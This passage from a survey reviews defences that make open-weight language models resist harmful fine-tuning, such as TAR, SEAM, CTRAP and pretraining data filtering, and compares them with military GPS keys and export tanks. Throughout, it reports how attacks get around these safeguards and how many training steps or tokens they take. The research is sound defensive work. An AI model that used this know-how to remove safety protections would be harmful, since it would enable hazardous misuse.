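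The hazardous biology text consisted of 7,558 passages about cell biology from a large public collection and 54,258 from a second biology dataset. The cybersecurity text consisted of about 18,000 written explanations of how people had solved hacking puzzles, and the chemistry text came from a private dataset. The simulated attacker received 80 per cent of each dataset, and the defender tested the attacked model on the rest.

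The researchers tested the finished models with multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that is close to the hazardous kind but not itself hazardous. Each model was subjected to 24 or 26 attacks, usually of 500 steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Subject | Unprotected model | Four other methods, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge, unprotected model | General knowledge, TAR before attack |
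|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 61.3–66.0 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.3–47.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3–42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

These results were much stronger than those of earlier methods, and Tamirisa and colleagues presented them as the first sign that strong tamper resistance might be possible for published language models. The figures come from a revised version of their paper, which corrected two faults. The first was hazardous material in the ordinary training text, and the second was in the order in which the test attacks used their data. With the second fault corrected, the protection was consistent for 500 steps but varied at 1,000.

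The protection also reduced general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. In the biology version, the score fell from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent, a loss of about 30 per cent of the model's original advantage over guessing. A developer could preserve more general knowledge by choosing a weaker setting. Reducing *λ*<sub>1</sub> from 4 to 1 kept the general knowledge score at 62.5 per cent, but the average attack then raised the biology score to 39.9 per cent instead of 35.2.

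TAR did less well at protecting refusals. After five attacks, the protected model complied with an average of 63.9 per cent of prompts designed to get around its refusals, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary Llama model. Before any attack, the protected model was less safe than the ordinary one, complying with 31.4 per cent of such prompts compared with 14.7 per cent. TAR also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3.

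Honest users could still fine-tune the protected models, at least on one subject. Training the biology version on economics raised its economics score from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent, while its score on the hazardous questions rose by only two points. However, when TAR suppressed hazardous knowledge during an attack, the model's general ability fell too. Some defences deliberately aim for this loss, which may be welcome when the user is an attacker, but it could also ruin the work of an honest user whose data included some restricted material.

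The simulated attacks clearly improved the protection. With only the initial safeguard, the average attack raised the biology score to 61.6 per cent. Longer simulated attacks made the protection last longer in testing, and simulating attacks of 64 steps was enough to resist many attacks of 500 steps. But the defender had to do far more work than the attacker. Over 750 rounds, TAR ran 48,000 simulated steps of fine-tuning, nearly a hundred times as many as the usual test attack.

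TAR's protection also depended on which attacks the researchers simulated during training. One kind of attack had broken earlier versions, reaching an average biology score of 58.7 per cent. When the researchers added a short form of that attack to the simulations, the score fell to 29.7 per cent. This shows that a developer can repair a weakness it discovers before release. However, the final version still protected unevenly against some attacks that differed from the simulated ones.

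AntiDote, a 2026 method, generates its own attacks during training. According to Zloczower and colleagues, one part of the system produces small sets of additional weights designed to make the model harmful, and the model is trained to resist them. The defender therefore does not have to list attacks in advance, but the training covers only the kinds of attack the system can produce.

### A finite model of the attacker

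Zloczower and colleagues compared fifteen defences and classified twelve as anchoring. The other three are self-destruction defences, which let harmful fine-tuning proceed but are designed to make it ruin the model's general ability. The comparison also groups the methods by how their training represents the future attacker. Among the methods not yet described, SAM-unlearning perturbs a model's weights within set limits while the model unlearns hazardous material. Antibody resembles Booster, MLAC was a 2023 forerunner of TAR, and KT-IPA combines removing harmful representations with simulating attacks.

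| How training represents the attacker | Methods | What limits the preparation |
|---|---|---|
| As a disturbance of limited size | Vaccine, Targeted Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX | The size of the disturbance, or how far LoX moves the weights |
| As someone who needs existing harmful representations | RepNoise, KT-IPA | The representations and harmful examples available during training |
| As a simulated attack | Booster, Antibody, MLAC, TAR, AntiDote, KT-IPA; also CTRAP (self-destruction) | The length and variety of the simulated attacks |
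| As someone whose progress can be tied to damage elsewhere | SEAM and SDD (both self-destruction) | The link that training created between harmful and ordinary behaviour |

The boundaries between these groups are not perfectly clear. Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote with the first group in their table but describe it with the third, where it fits better.

The main argument against these methods is that each assumes an attacker with fixed limits, and nothing enforces those limits after release. Vaccine's designer chooses the largest disturbance to defend against, and TAR's designer chooses to simulate 64 steps of an attacker's training. The real attacker sees the released weights and then decides how long to train. Each training step also changes the weights that contain the defence, so the attacker may eventually move the model out of the region where the defence works.

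Vaccine and Booster were designed for fine-tuning services. Limited protection can be useful there because the company runs the training and can stop customers from going far beyond the limits of that protection. Those limits matter much more when the developer publishes the weights.

The argument does not show how soon a particular defence will fail. TAR resisted many attacks that ran about eight times as long as those used in its training, and a defence could in principle last longer than most attackers would persist, but its developer would have to test whether it does. When Zloczower and colleagues tried longer attacks on six of the fifteen defences, the model ended up more harmful than at release in all 72 runs, though some of the models also lost much of their general ability.

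## Equipment and models that lose function when compromised

Some defenders aim for the loss of ability that Zloczower and colleagues saw in some of the attacked models. The opponent may still use or alter the equipment or model, but it then works badly.

Degradation means that an object survives but works less well for its new holder than it did for its owner. Erasure is meant to keep a secret from the captor. A version weakened before sale is also different, because it is equally weak for the buyer. Degradation starts later, when the owner stops supplying something the object needs or the holder tampers with it.

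### Receivers without current keys

Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites broadcast an open signal for everyone and encrypted signals for authorised military receivers. According to Inside GNSS's *The Empty Field that Wasn’t*, a military receiver stores its key in a tamper-resistant module, and some keys last only a day. A receiver without a current key falls back to the open signal.

Losing access to the encrypted signals is a mild penalty. The United States stopped deliberately reducing the accuracy of the open signal in 2000, so the captor can still find its position about as well as someone with a civilian receiver. The captor does lose the encrypted signals' resistance to jamming, which drowns a signal out, and to spoofing, which imitates it. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, supported the encryption because it forces adversaries onto the open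 signal, which American forces can jam if necessary while they go on using an encrypted one.

A captured receiver loses the encrypted signals when its key expires. This requires no sensor and no decision by the owner, who may not know about the capture. But keys also expire for friendly troops, and the American military has hundreds of thousands of receivers. For most of the system's history, somebody had to carry a loading device to each receiver to renew its key. A unit that missed its turn lost the encrypted signals until somebody could reach it.

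The United States has since found a way to send keys through the satellites. A receiver that is switched on and has the current key can pick up the next one, encrypted under the current key. This is convenient but seems to weaken the penalty, because a captor that keeps a receiver running might also keep getting keys unless the operators can exclude it.

The public evidence for this traffic is indirect. Inside GNSS analysed 12.16 million recordings of a small field in the open signal, made between 2007 and early 2026. The contents looked random, as encrypted data should, and from 2012 to 2021 they changed about once a day. An official briefing dated the start of continuous key distribution to March 2011, a few months before the daily pattern began. *GPS As a Key Distribution Platform* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a researcher who called the match between the data and an official presentation "the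 smoking gun". The match is persuasive, but no outsider has decrypted the messages. Since May 2022 the contents have changed much less often, for reasons that are still unclear.

### Iran's F-14s

Iran's F-14s are the best-known test of how an embargo affects fighter aircraft, and some were still in service four decades after the revolution of 1979, despite the loss of American support. An embargo should hurt a fighter more than a radio receiver, because a fighter needs far more from its supplier. The United States delivered 79 F-14s to the Shah's government in the 1970s and cut off support after the revolution. Iran flew them throughout its war with Iraq in the 1980s.

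It managed this by stripping some aircraft to repair others, making parts at home and buying parts through smugglers. To curb the smuggling, the Pentagon had many of the US Navy's own F-14 airframes shredded after the Navy retired them in 2006, and Congress banned the sale of surplus F-14 parts.

The embargo left Iran able to keep only a fraction of the aircraft fit to fly at any one time, although outside estimates of that fraction vary widely. It did not ground the fleet, because a spare part is a physical object that another aircraft, factory or dealer can supply. With 79 aircraft, Iran could also strip some for parts to keep the rest flying, which the captor of a single aircraft cannot do.

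Newer aircraft may be harder to maintain because they depend more on software and on mission data, the files that help an aircraft's sensors recognise the radars and weapons they are likely to meet. Without new files, an aircraft can still fly, but it will recognise fewer threats as its opponents change their equipment. An operator cannot get new files from a scrapyard, though a capable state might write its own. The F-14 is from an earlier generation, so its history offers little evidence of how well that would work.

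### The first proposal for models

A captured military GPS receiver without a key is little more useful to its captor than a commercial one. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) set a similar standard for published weights in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted to make a harmful task so hard to learn that an adversary would "rather start from scratch" than use the published model, while leaving the model useful for other work.

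They measured the attacker's advantage with *n* training examples as

*A*(*n*) = max<sub>*f*</sub> *M*(*f*(*w*, *D*<sub>*n*</sub>)) − max<sub>*f*</sub> *M*(*f*(*w*<sub>random</sub>, *D*<sub>*n*</sub>)).

Here *D*<sub>*n*</sub> is the attacker's *n* examples, *f* is a way of fine-tuning on them, and *M* is the resulting score on the harmful task. The first term is the best score the attacker can reach from the published weights *w*, and the second is the best score from random weights. If the scores are 85 and 60 per cent, the published model gives the attacker an advantage of 25 percentage points. The defence succeeds completely if the advantage is zero or less.

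The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies. The researchers wanted the model to identify a person's profession but not their gender. Identifying gender stood in for a government's use of software to pick out members of a minority. The researchers first had to replace every pronoun with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a model with random weights could learn to identify gender with over 90 per cent accuracy from ten examples, and blocking the task in the trained model would have been pointless.

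Their training method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), repeatedly simulated an attacker learning to identify gender. It then adjusted the original weights to make that attacker do worse, while also training the model to identify professions. But a model that always answers a two-choice question wrongly still reveals the right answer, because the attacker can reverse its answers. The researchers therefore let the simulated attacker correct for such reversals, which helped slightly.

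They gave an attacker 50 attempts at finding the best way to fine-tune the model and repeated the search six times. The attacker did about as well as with random weights, regardless of the number of examples. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to achieve this against attacks of up to 1,000 steps. An older method, which removed information about gender without simulating fine-tuning, had no apparent effect.

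The protected model could still learn to identify professions from a few examples, and did so better than the ordinary BERT-tiny, although the defence's training had already included that task. Henderson and colleagues presented the experiment as a first step and warned against overconfidence. They tested one tiny model and one blocked task, and the defender had to know that task in advance.

Despite its name, the self-destructing model keeps working after an attack, and the attacker fails at only one task. This is why Zloczower and colleagues count MLAC as an anchoring defence. Three methods published in 2025 come closer to literal self-destruction.

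### Making harmful training destructive

In *SDD* (self-degraded defence), Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer harmful requests with well-written but irrelevant text. A request for help bullying a child online might get a short biography of J.K. Rowling. They made about 8,000 such pairs and replaced any answer that happened to be related to the request.

Fine-tuning a model on a harmful answer makes that answer more likely and the model's previous answer less likely. That previous answer is normally a refusal, which an attacker wants to remove, but with SDD it is a piece of good writing. Chen and colleagues argue that making good writing less likely damages the model's general ability. Their theorem shows only that this can happen under some conditions in a simplified model, so their argument depends on the experiments.

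Llama-2-7B-chat with SDD scored 47.0 per cent on a broad multiple-choice test before any attack and 29.3 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. Guessing would score 25 per cent. After an attack with 100 harmful examples, 80 per cent of the unprotected model's answers received the worst possible harm rating, compared with none of the protected model's. Some of the protected model's answers may still have been harmful, because the measure counts only the worst rating. The comparison of general ability doesn't include the unprotected model after the same attack, so it doesn't show how much of the drop was due to SDD.

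Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, specify the damage more directly. Their "collapse trap" minimises

*L*<sub>a</sub>(*w*) + *λ* × *L*<sub>collapse</sub>(*w*′),

where *L*<sub>a</sub> is the loss on ordinary safety and helpfulness training, and *w*′ is the weights after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning. *L*<sub>collapse</sub> is low when the model writes the word "error" regardless of the text before it. Booster also simulates one harmful step, but it trains the model so that the step achieves little. CTRAP trains it so that the step pushes it towards collapse.

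Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for companies that fine-tune models for customers. After fine-tuning on a customer's 500 harmful examples, Google's Gemma 2 9B gave harmful responses 65.5 per cent of the time without CTRAP and 11.3 per cent with it. With CTRAP, one answer began "There are no" and then repeated "error" to the end.

That answer is a sign of collapse, but the main results measure harmfulness rather than general ability. The paper also reports that the collapse loss rises during an attack, though by its own definition a collapse should lower it. The evidence that CTRAP makes models less harmful is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does so through collapse.

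### Gradients that oppose each other

SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, links the harmful and ordinary tasks through their gradients. A gradient is the list of slopes that training uses, one for each weight. Let *g*<sub>h</sub> be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and *g*<sub>o</sub> the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. SEAM's training reduces

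cos(*g*<sub>h</sub>, *g*<sub>o</sub>) = (*g*<sub>h</sub> · *g*<sub>o</sub>) / (‖*g*<sub>h</sub>‖ ‖*g*<sub>o</sub>‖),

which is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are exactly opposed. A small step of harmful fine-tuning changes the weights by −*ηg*<sub>h</sub>, and so changes the ordinary loss by about −*η*(*g*<sub>h</sub> · *g*<sub>o</sub>). If the gradients are opposed, this number is positive and the model gets worse at ordinary tasks.

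Suppose a model has two weights, and an attacker takes one step with a learning rate *η* of 0.1. The harmful gradient is (1, 2), so the step changes the weights by −0.1 and −0.2.

| | Unlinked tasks | Opposed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful gradient | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Ordinary gradient | (2, −1) | (−1, −2) |
| Change in harmful loss | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Change in ordinary loss | 0 | +0.5 |

The attacker makes the same progress on the harmful task in both cases, but when the tasks are opposed, every gain comes with an equal loss of ordinary ability. An honest user who trains the second model on ordinary text makes it less harmful. This is the intended effect, but in a real model the gradients change as the weights move, and the arithmetic does not guarantee that they stay opposed throughout an attack.

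SEAM's loss has two other parts. One raises the model's loss on harmful data before release, so that the attacker has to take more training steps and does more damage to the model. The other trains the model to refuse. To reduce the cosine exactly, the developer would need to know how each component of the gradients changes with each weight, which for seven billion weights means about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> numbers. SEAM instead shifts the weights very slightly, recalculates the gradients and measures the difference.

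The main experiments, repeated 20 times, used Llama-2-7B and attacks with 1,000 harmful examples. Under the gentlest attack, the average harmfulness score was 2.6 with SEAM and 47.3 without it, and the protected model kept most of its general ability. Under the most aggressive attack, the protected model scored zero for harmfulness, and its average on four general tests fell from about 51 per cent before the attack to 26.6 per cent. The unprotected model scored 79.5 for harmfulness and still averaged 50.2 per cent on the general tests.

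That last figure is also evidence in SDD's favor. If harmful fine-tuning barely reduces an ordinary Llama model's ability, SDD probably caused much of the drop that Chen and colleagues measured, although the two teams used different attacks.

When Wang and colleagues left out the cosine term, the attacks hardly affected general ability, so the opposed gradients seem to cause the collapse. SEAM also worked against categories of harm missing from its training data. One attack of a different kind succeeded almost as often as it did on the unprotected model, until the researchers added further training.

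### Withheld inputs and editable penalties

The military examples work because the equipment needs something from outside that its holder lacks. Someone who takes a GPS receiver apart will not find next month's key, because the owner hasn't sent it yet. The embargo on Iran was weaker because other suppliers could provide the missing parts, but Iran still had to find or make them.

A self-destructing model is released with everything it needs to work. The penalty consists of a relationship between weights, all of which the attacker holds and can change. The attacker can also measure the two gradients and see how they interact, as the developer did.

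The two kinds of penalty also start differently. A military key expires even if the captor leaves the receiver alone, but a model with SEAM loses ability only if the attacker trains it in a direction that the developer anticipated. The model doesn't get worse in storage, however long the attacker keeps it. A prompt that gets past its refusals also brings no penalty, because it doesn't change the weights.

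Still, unlike withheld keys, a penalty inside the weights doesn't make honest users depend on a supplier. A hospital could run the model offline for years without asking the developer for anything, and the developer wouldn't have to keep distributing keys.

### Damage to ordinary users

A penalty triggered by changing the weights could also affect people who fine-tune a model for honest reasons. All three 2025 papers tested this. With SDD, the model's score on the multiple-choice test rose from 47.0 to 49.1 per cent after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on three harmless tasks, with and without each of the other two defences. The CTRAP figures are averages for three models and the SEAM figures are for Llama-2-7B, so the two defences can't be compared with each other.

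| Task | With CTRAP | Without CTRAP | With SEAM | Without SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether film reviews are favourable | 93.7 | 93.0 | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| Sorting news stories by topic | 84.9 | 85.6 | 89.7 | 90.0 |
| School mathematics | 40.7 | 40.7 | 17.3 | 18.8 |

These differences are small. SEAM also made little difference when the researchers fine-tuned on medical questions or on law and politics.

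Honest work that resembles an attack is a harder case. Suppose a toxicology laboratory trains the two-weight model with opposed tasks on data whose gradient is (1, 1). One step would change each weight by −0.1 and raise the ordinary loss by 0.3.

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they fine-tuned the protected model on 2,000 harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. Its average on the general tests rose from 50.8 to 52.4 per cent, and the share of safe requests that it wrongly refused fell from 16 to 8 per cent. They also tried ordinary data in which a fifth of the examples were harmful. The model kept its general ability and scored 9.5 for harmfulness, compared with 76.6 without SEAM. A few harmful examples in an honest user's data are therefore unlikely to ruin the model. A company that trains a model to recognise abuse would need many harmful examples, and might be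 more likely to ruin it.

SEAM can make a model perform worse even before anyone fine-tunes it. It reduced Llama-2-7B's average on the general tests by less than a point, but on a newer Llama model with eight billion weights it cut the average from 61.5 to 55.2 per cent.

### Restoring lost ability

An attacker who ruins a model might try to repair it with more training, much as Iran rebuilt worn-out aircraft. Wang and colleagues tried this on a Llama-2-7B model whose score on the general tests had collapsed to 24.5 per cent. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of ordinary data, harmful data or an equal mixture. The best result was 25.8 per cent, compared with 51.6 per cent for the original model, and the attempt took about 50 times as much computing as the attack.

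The paper concludes that full restoration might cost about as much as training a model from scratch. The experiment suggests that the damage is deep, but it covers only one model and one way of retraining. Because the attempt failed, it doesn't show how much a successful restoration would cost.

An attacker seldom needs to repair a ruined copy of a model, because they still have the original file. Whether a ruined copy can be repaired therefore matters less than whether any method can turn the published weights into a model that is both harmful and capable.

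Wang and colleagues tested several such routes. In one series of attacks, the attacker also trained the model on ordinary tasks to preserve its general ability. The model's average score for general ability stayed between 42 and 45 per cent, well above collapse, but its harmfulness score never exceeded 9.4, compared with at least 65.7 for the unprotected model. This is encouraging because the attacker kept much of the model's ability and still gained little.

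However, the same people designed the defence and chose the attacks. They did not test it against an attacker who pursues one specific harmful task while protecting the model's other abilities, and they leave that case to future work. Zloczower and colleagues ran their longer attacks on SDD and CTRAP but not on SEAM.

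## Leaving sensitive capabilities out before export or release

A model protected by SEAM or SDD still contains harmful knowledge, so its developer has to hope that nobody finds a way to use that knowledge without ruining the model. Leaving that knowledge out of the model from the start avoids this problem, because attackers then have nothing to extract.

Armed forces sell export variants, which are versions of a weapon with sensitive components or capabilities left out or reduced. The nearest equivalent for AI models is data filtering, in which the developer removes hazardous material from the training data so the model never learns it.

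### Tanks without their best armour

Since the late 1980s, many Abrams tanks built for American forces have had armour containing depleted uranium, a very dense metal, according to The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tanks In U.S. Inventory Have Armor Too Secret To Send*. The exact mixture is secret. When President Joe Biden promised Ukraine 31 Abrams in January 2023, the Kyiv Independent reported that federal policy forbade exporting any tank with the classified armour.

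The United States therefore could not ship the M1A2 tanks it already had. According to Militarnyi's *The first Abrams in battle in Ukraine*, it would have had to make a special export version at its only tank factory, in Ohio. Baldor (2023) reported that building and shipping these tanks could take a year or two, so the Pentagon chose refurbished M1A1s, an older model, which it hoped to deliver in eight to ten months.

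The older tanks needed conversion too. According to Trench Art, a newsletter, contractors opened the turrets and replaced the uranium with tungsten. Militarnyi describes ordinary armoured steel as the usual substitute in exported M1A2s. Outsiders can't easily check either account because the armour is classified.

Ukraine received Abrams tanks without the uranium armour. Vialko's *Ukrainian Forces find alternative armor for Abrams tanks* summarises a Business Insider report that this made the tanks significantly more vulnerable to drones and artillery, and that Ukrainian forces looked for a replacement. One crew member told Trench Art that his battalion wanted explosive armour tiles on the turrets as well as the sides. It is hard to tell how much the missing uranium mattered, since a tank's heaviest armour faces forward and drones can strike from above or behind.

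The United States still risked exposing whatever it left in the tanks. Russian forces captured at least one Abrams and put it on display in Moscow in 2024. Their engineers could study its engine, gun and sights, but they could not learn the secret armour mixture from it.

The Soviet Union had taken a similar approach with its T-72 tank. The T-72M, an export version, had a turret of plain cast steel, while the Soviet army's own T-72A had a layered one. When Germany reunified in 1990, the West German army inherited several hundred East German T-72s. It could take apart the gun and automatic loader, but it could learn little about the layered turrets from the plain ones.

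Exporters may also reduce a weapon's capabilities to limit what the recipient can do with it, even when there is no secret to protect. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that the United States had sent Ukraine howitzers without GPS and rocket launchers restricted to short ranges. Observers thought American officials wanted to avoid a confrontation with Russia. Restricting use in this way is closer than protecting secrets to what the developer of an open-weight model wants.

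### Planning for export

Leaving a component out is easier if the designer planned for this from the start. An exportability feature is a part of the design that makes a weapon safer to sell, such as a compartment that can hold either a secret radio or an ordinary one. *Defense Exportability Features*, a Department of Defense page, describes a pilot programme that Congress authorised in 2011 to build such features into selected systems during their development. The department hoped to sell equipment abroad sooner and more cheaply. DSCU (2024), a textbook from the Defense Security Cooperation University, likewise advises considering what the United States could release before a foreign government makes a formal request.

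Under the U.S. Code's *Technology protection features activities*, the contractor normally pays half the cost of this work. The statute includes anti-tamper in the protective features, so an export variant may both leave out sensitive capabilities and use the methods described earlier. A December 2023 law gave the department three years to revise its guidance so that major programmes determine whether their systems are exportable as part of planning how to protect them.

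Officials can also change a weapon after a buyer asks for it. GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) reports that about 7,000 foreign sales a year go through a review of the technology involved. When reviewers refuse a request, officials often try to find a version the reviewers can approve. If the only objection is to a communications device, for example, officials may look for a different device.

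An exporter can leave out a radio because it is a separate part. An ordinary language model has no separate part that holds its knowledge of pathogens, so its developer has to leave that knowledge out earlier, when choosing the training data.

### Filtering in *Deep Ignorance*

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of language models. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with filtering and some without.

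Their full filter has two stages. The first searches each document for words on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Nearly 92 per cent of documents contain fewer than two of these words and go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a classifier checks the rest. The classifier is a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents, and it can distinguish a paper on a dangerous technique from a news story that happens to mention two diseases. Running it took about 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the main model.

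The classifier was used less in filtering data for the main comparison's two filtered models than this description suggests. The "strong filter" used only the blocklist and removed every document it caught, 8.42 per cent of those in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. The "weak filter" also used only the blocklist in the main stage, but added the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96 per cent. Both filters therefore removed many harmless documents.

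The researchers tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge related to biological threats. Someone can score 46 per cent without knowing the subject by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

The researchers therefore discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together. The filtered models scored at about chance on this test. On the multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but still somewhat better than chance. The researchers found no overall loss of ability outside biology.

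### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest existing ways to make a trained model unlearn something. Circuit breaking changes the model so that its activations on hazardous text point in a very different direction from before, while its activations on ordinary text change little. They also tried a version that trained the model against deliberate disturbances of its activations.

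Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking suppressed the hazardous knowledge about as well as filtering did. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology text, over about 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models stayed substantially resistant throughout, more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking. Most earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps.

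The difference was even clearer with harmless fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. This would be expected if circuit breaking only hides knowledge, since almost any change to the weights might uncover it. A filtered model has to learn the missing facts from new data, and the Wikipedia text did not contain them.

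O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones. They had another model rewrite biology papers to contain errors and added the altered papers to the training data. This brought no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing.

The resistance is impressive compared with earlier defences, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these attacks would cost about $50 in computing. They also describe the result less favourably than O'Brien and colleagues, who say the models resisted for up to 10,000 steps. Maiwald and colleagues say it takes up to 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance. Both could be right if the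 scores climbed slowly towards those of the unfiltered model, but the second description is much less reassuring to a developer.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not a lot. Someone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands for little extra money. The researchers think good training data may be the greater obstacle, since WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

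### Hazardous text in the prompt

Filtering keeps facts out of a model, but the model can still use facts supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so combining it with filtering helped. However, none of the defences, alone or combined, held up when the model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question.

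The researchers point out that someone who can find the right passage can read it without a model, which limits how much the model adds. That is a fair reply when the answer is in a single abstract, but it is less reassuring when a model can search hundreds of papers, work out which ones matter and explain them to a beginner.

An export tank has a similar weakness, because its buyer can bolt on armour from another supplier. But that takes a workshop and adds weight, while the user of a filtered model only has to paste in some text.

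### The result with gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a much less encouraging case, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, which removed some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. It also roughly halved the amount of training text drawn from several biology datasets.

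Wallace and colleagues tested whether this had helped by comparing the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not hide what the models knew. The two did about equally well on biology tests, and the researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

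Casper and colleagues cite this as a case in which filtering was ineffective, and suggest that its success may depend on how a developer does it. But the comparison mostly tested the effect of halving the number of biology papers. Half is still an enormous number, and many of the missing papers would have repeated facts found in the rest. To keep a fact out of a model, a developer has to remove nearly every source of it. The result is therefore weak evidence against the kind of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, but it is a good reason not to trust a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data unless we know how much it removed.

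Wallace and colleagues conclude that an attacker who trained gpt-oss on more biology might not gain much, since halving the biology data did so little harm.

### Facts, attitudes and skills

Filtering seems to work better on facts than on attitudes. Other researchers have removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found that they were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning.

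They suggest an explanation that fits the evidence so far but is still a hypothesis. A detailed scientific fact appears in only a few documents, and a model that never reads them is unlikely to work it out. Being rude, or willing to help with a crime, does not depend on precise knowledge, so there are no particular documents to remove. A model may also need to have seen abuse to recognise and reject it.

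Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and Casper and colleagues similarly report weaker results for niche scientific topics. Filtering out a whole field also removes much of the surrounding material from which a model might infer what is missing.

Skills such as hacking are even harder to leave out. Someone who defends a computer network has to find its weaknesses in much the same way as an attacker does. Removing everything about breaking into computers would make the model much less useful to the defender, so it is more like leaving out a tank's gun than leaving out its uranium. Casper and colleagues treat how to remove such skills without losing the legitimate uses as an open problem.

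### Filtering in larger models

Studies in 2026 trained smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* did, but several trained models of increasing size to test whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. If an article about growing vegetables contains one sentence about salmonella, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, while a token filter can hide only that sentence.

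The researchers express the effect of filtering as lost training compute. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the compute, filtering has caused a hundredfold slowdown on medicine. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 times with document filtering and more than 7,000 times with token filtering. Both figures grew with model size.

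*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models with up to five billion weights. As the models got larger, the gap between filtered and unfiltered versions widened on the removed subject and stayed small on the others. Maiwald and colleagues found the trend in models with up to three billion weights that work with proteins instead of words. When they left viral proteins out of the training data, the larger models generally lost more of their ability to make predictions about viruses.

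These results suggest that a larger filtered model will fall further behind its unfiltered equivalent, but it won't necessarily be harder to retrain. Maiwald and colleagues recovered nearly all the lost performance by fine-tuning on the missing proteins, for less than $80 of computing even with the largest model. The cost rose with model size, but between the two largest models it rose about as much as expected from the larger model's higher cost per token, so the amount of training data needed may hardly have changed.

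Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured this more directly, again with medicine. They removed the most heavily medical documents, which made up 20 per cent of the training text, then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took for a filtered model to match an unfiltered model's prediction error on such papers. They also tried adding an unlearning method called RMU after filtering, and filtering by token.

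The paper's own method, DETER, adds active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents makes the model worse at predicting them. The table shows how many million tokens an attacker needed.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
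|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

With document filtering alone, the attacker needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The largest model required no more than the smallest. Suppression raised the number about twentyfold for the largest model, with little damage to its general ability. Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings for that model, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others.

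A hundred thousand tokens is about 3,000 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, but the two figures measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their vocabulary and style, while WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge. The models and subjects also differed. Still, a developer should not assume that every filtered model will withstand training on 300 million tokens.

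### Removable modules

Filtering makes a model less useful to people with good reasons to want the missing knowledge, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for them, but that nearly doubles the cost of training. Roland and colleagues propose an approach closer to a weapon with planned exportability features.

The GRAM method adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, for example, the virology module always learns from them, while the rest of the network learns from them only some of the time. The developer can later remove the module, which also removes most of the model's virology knowledge. One training run can therefore produce a complete version for trusted users and several with one or more modules removed.

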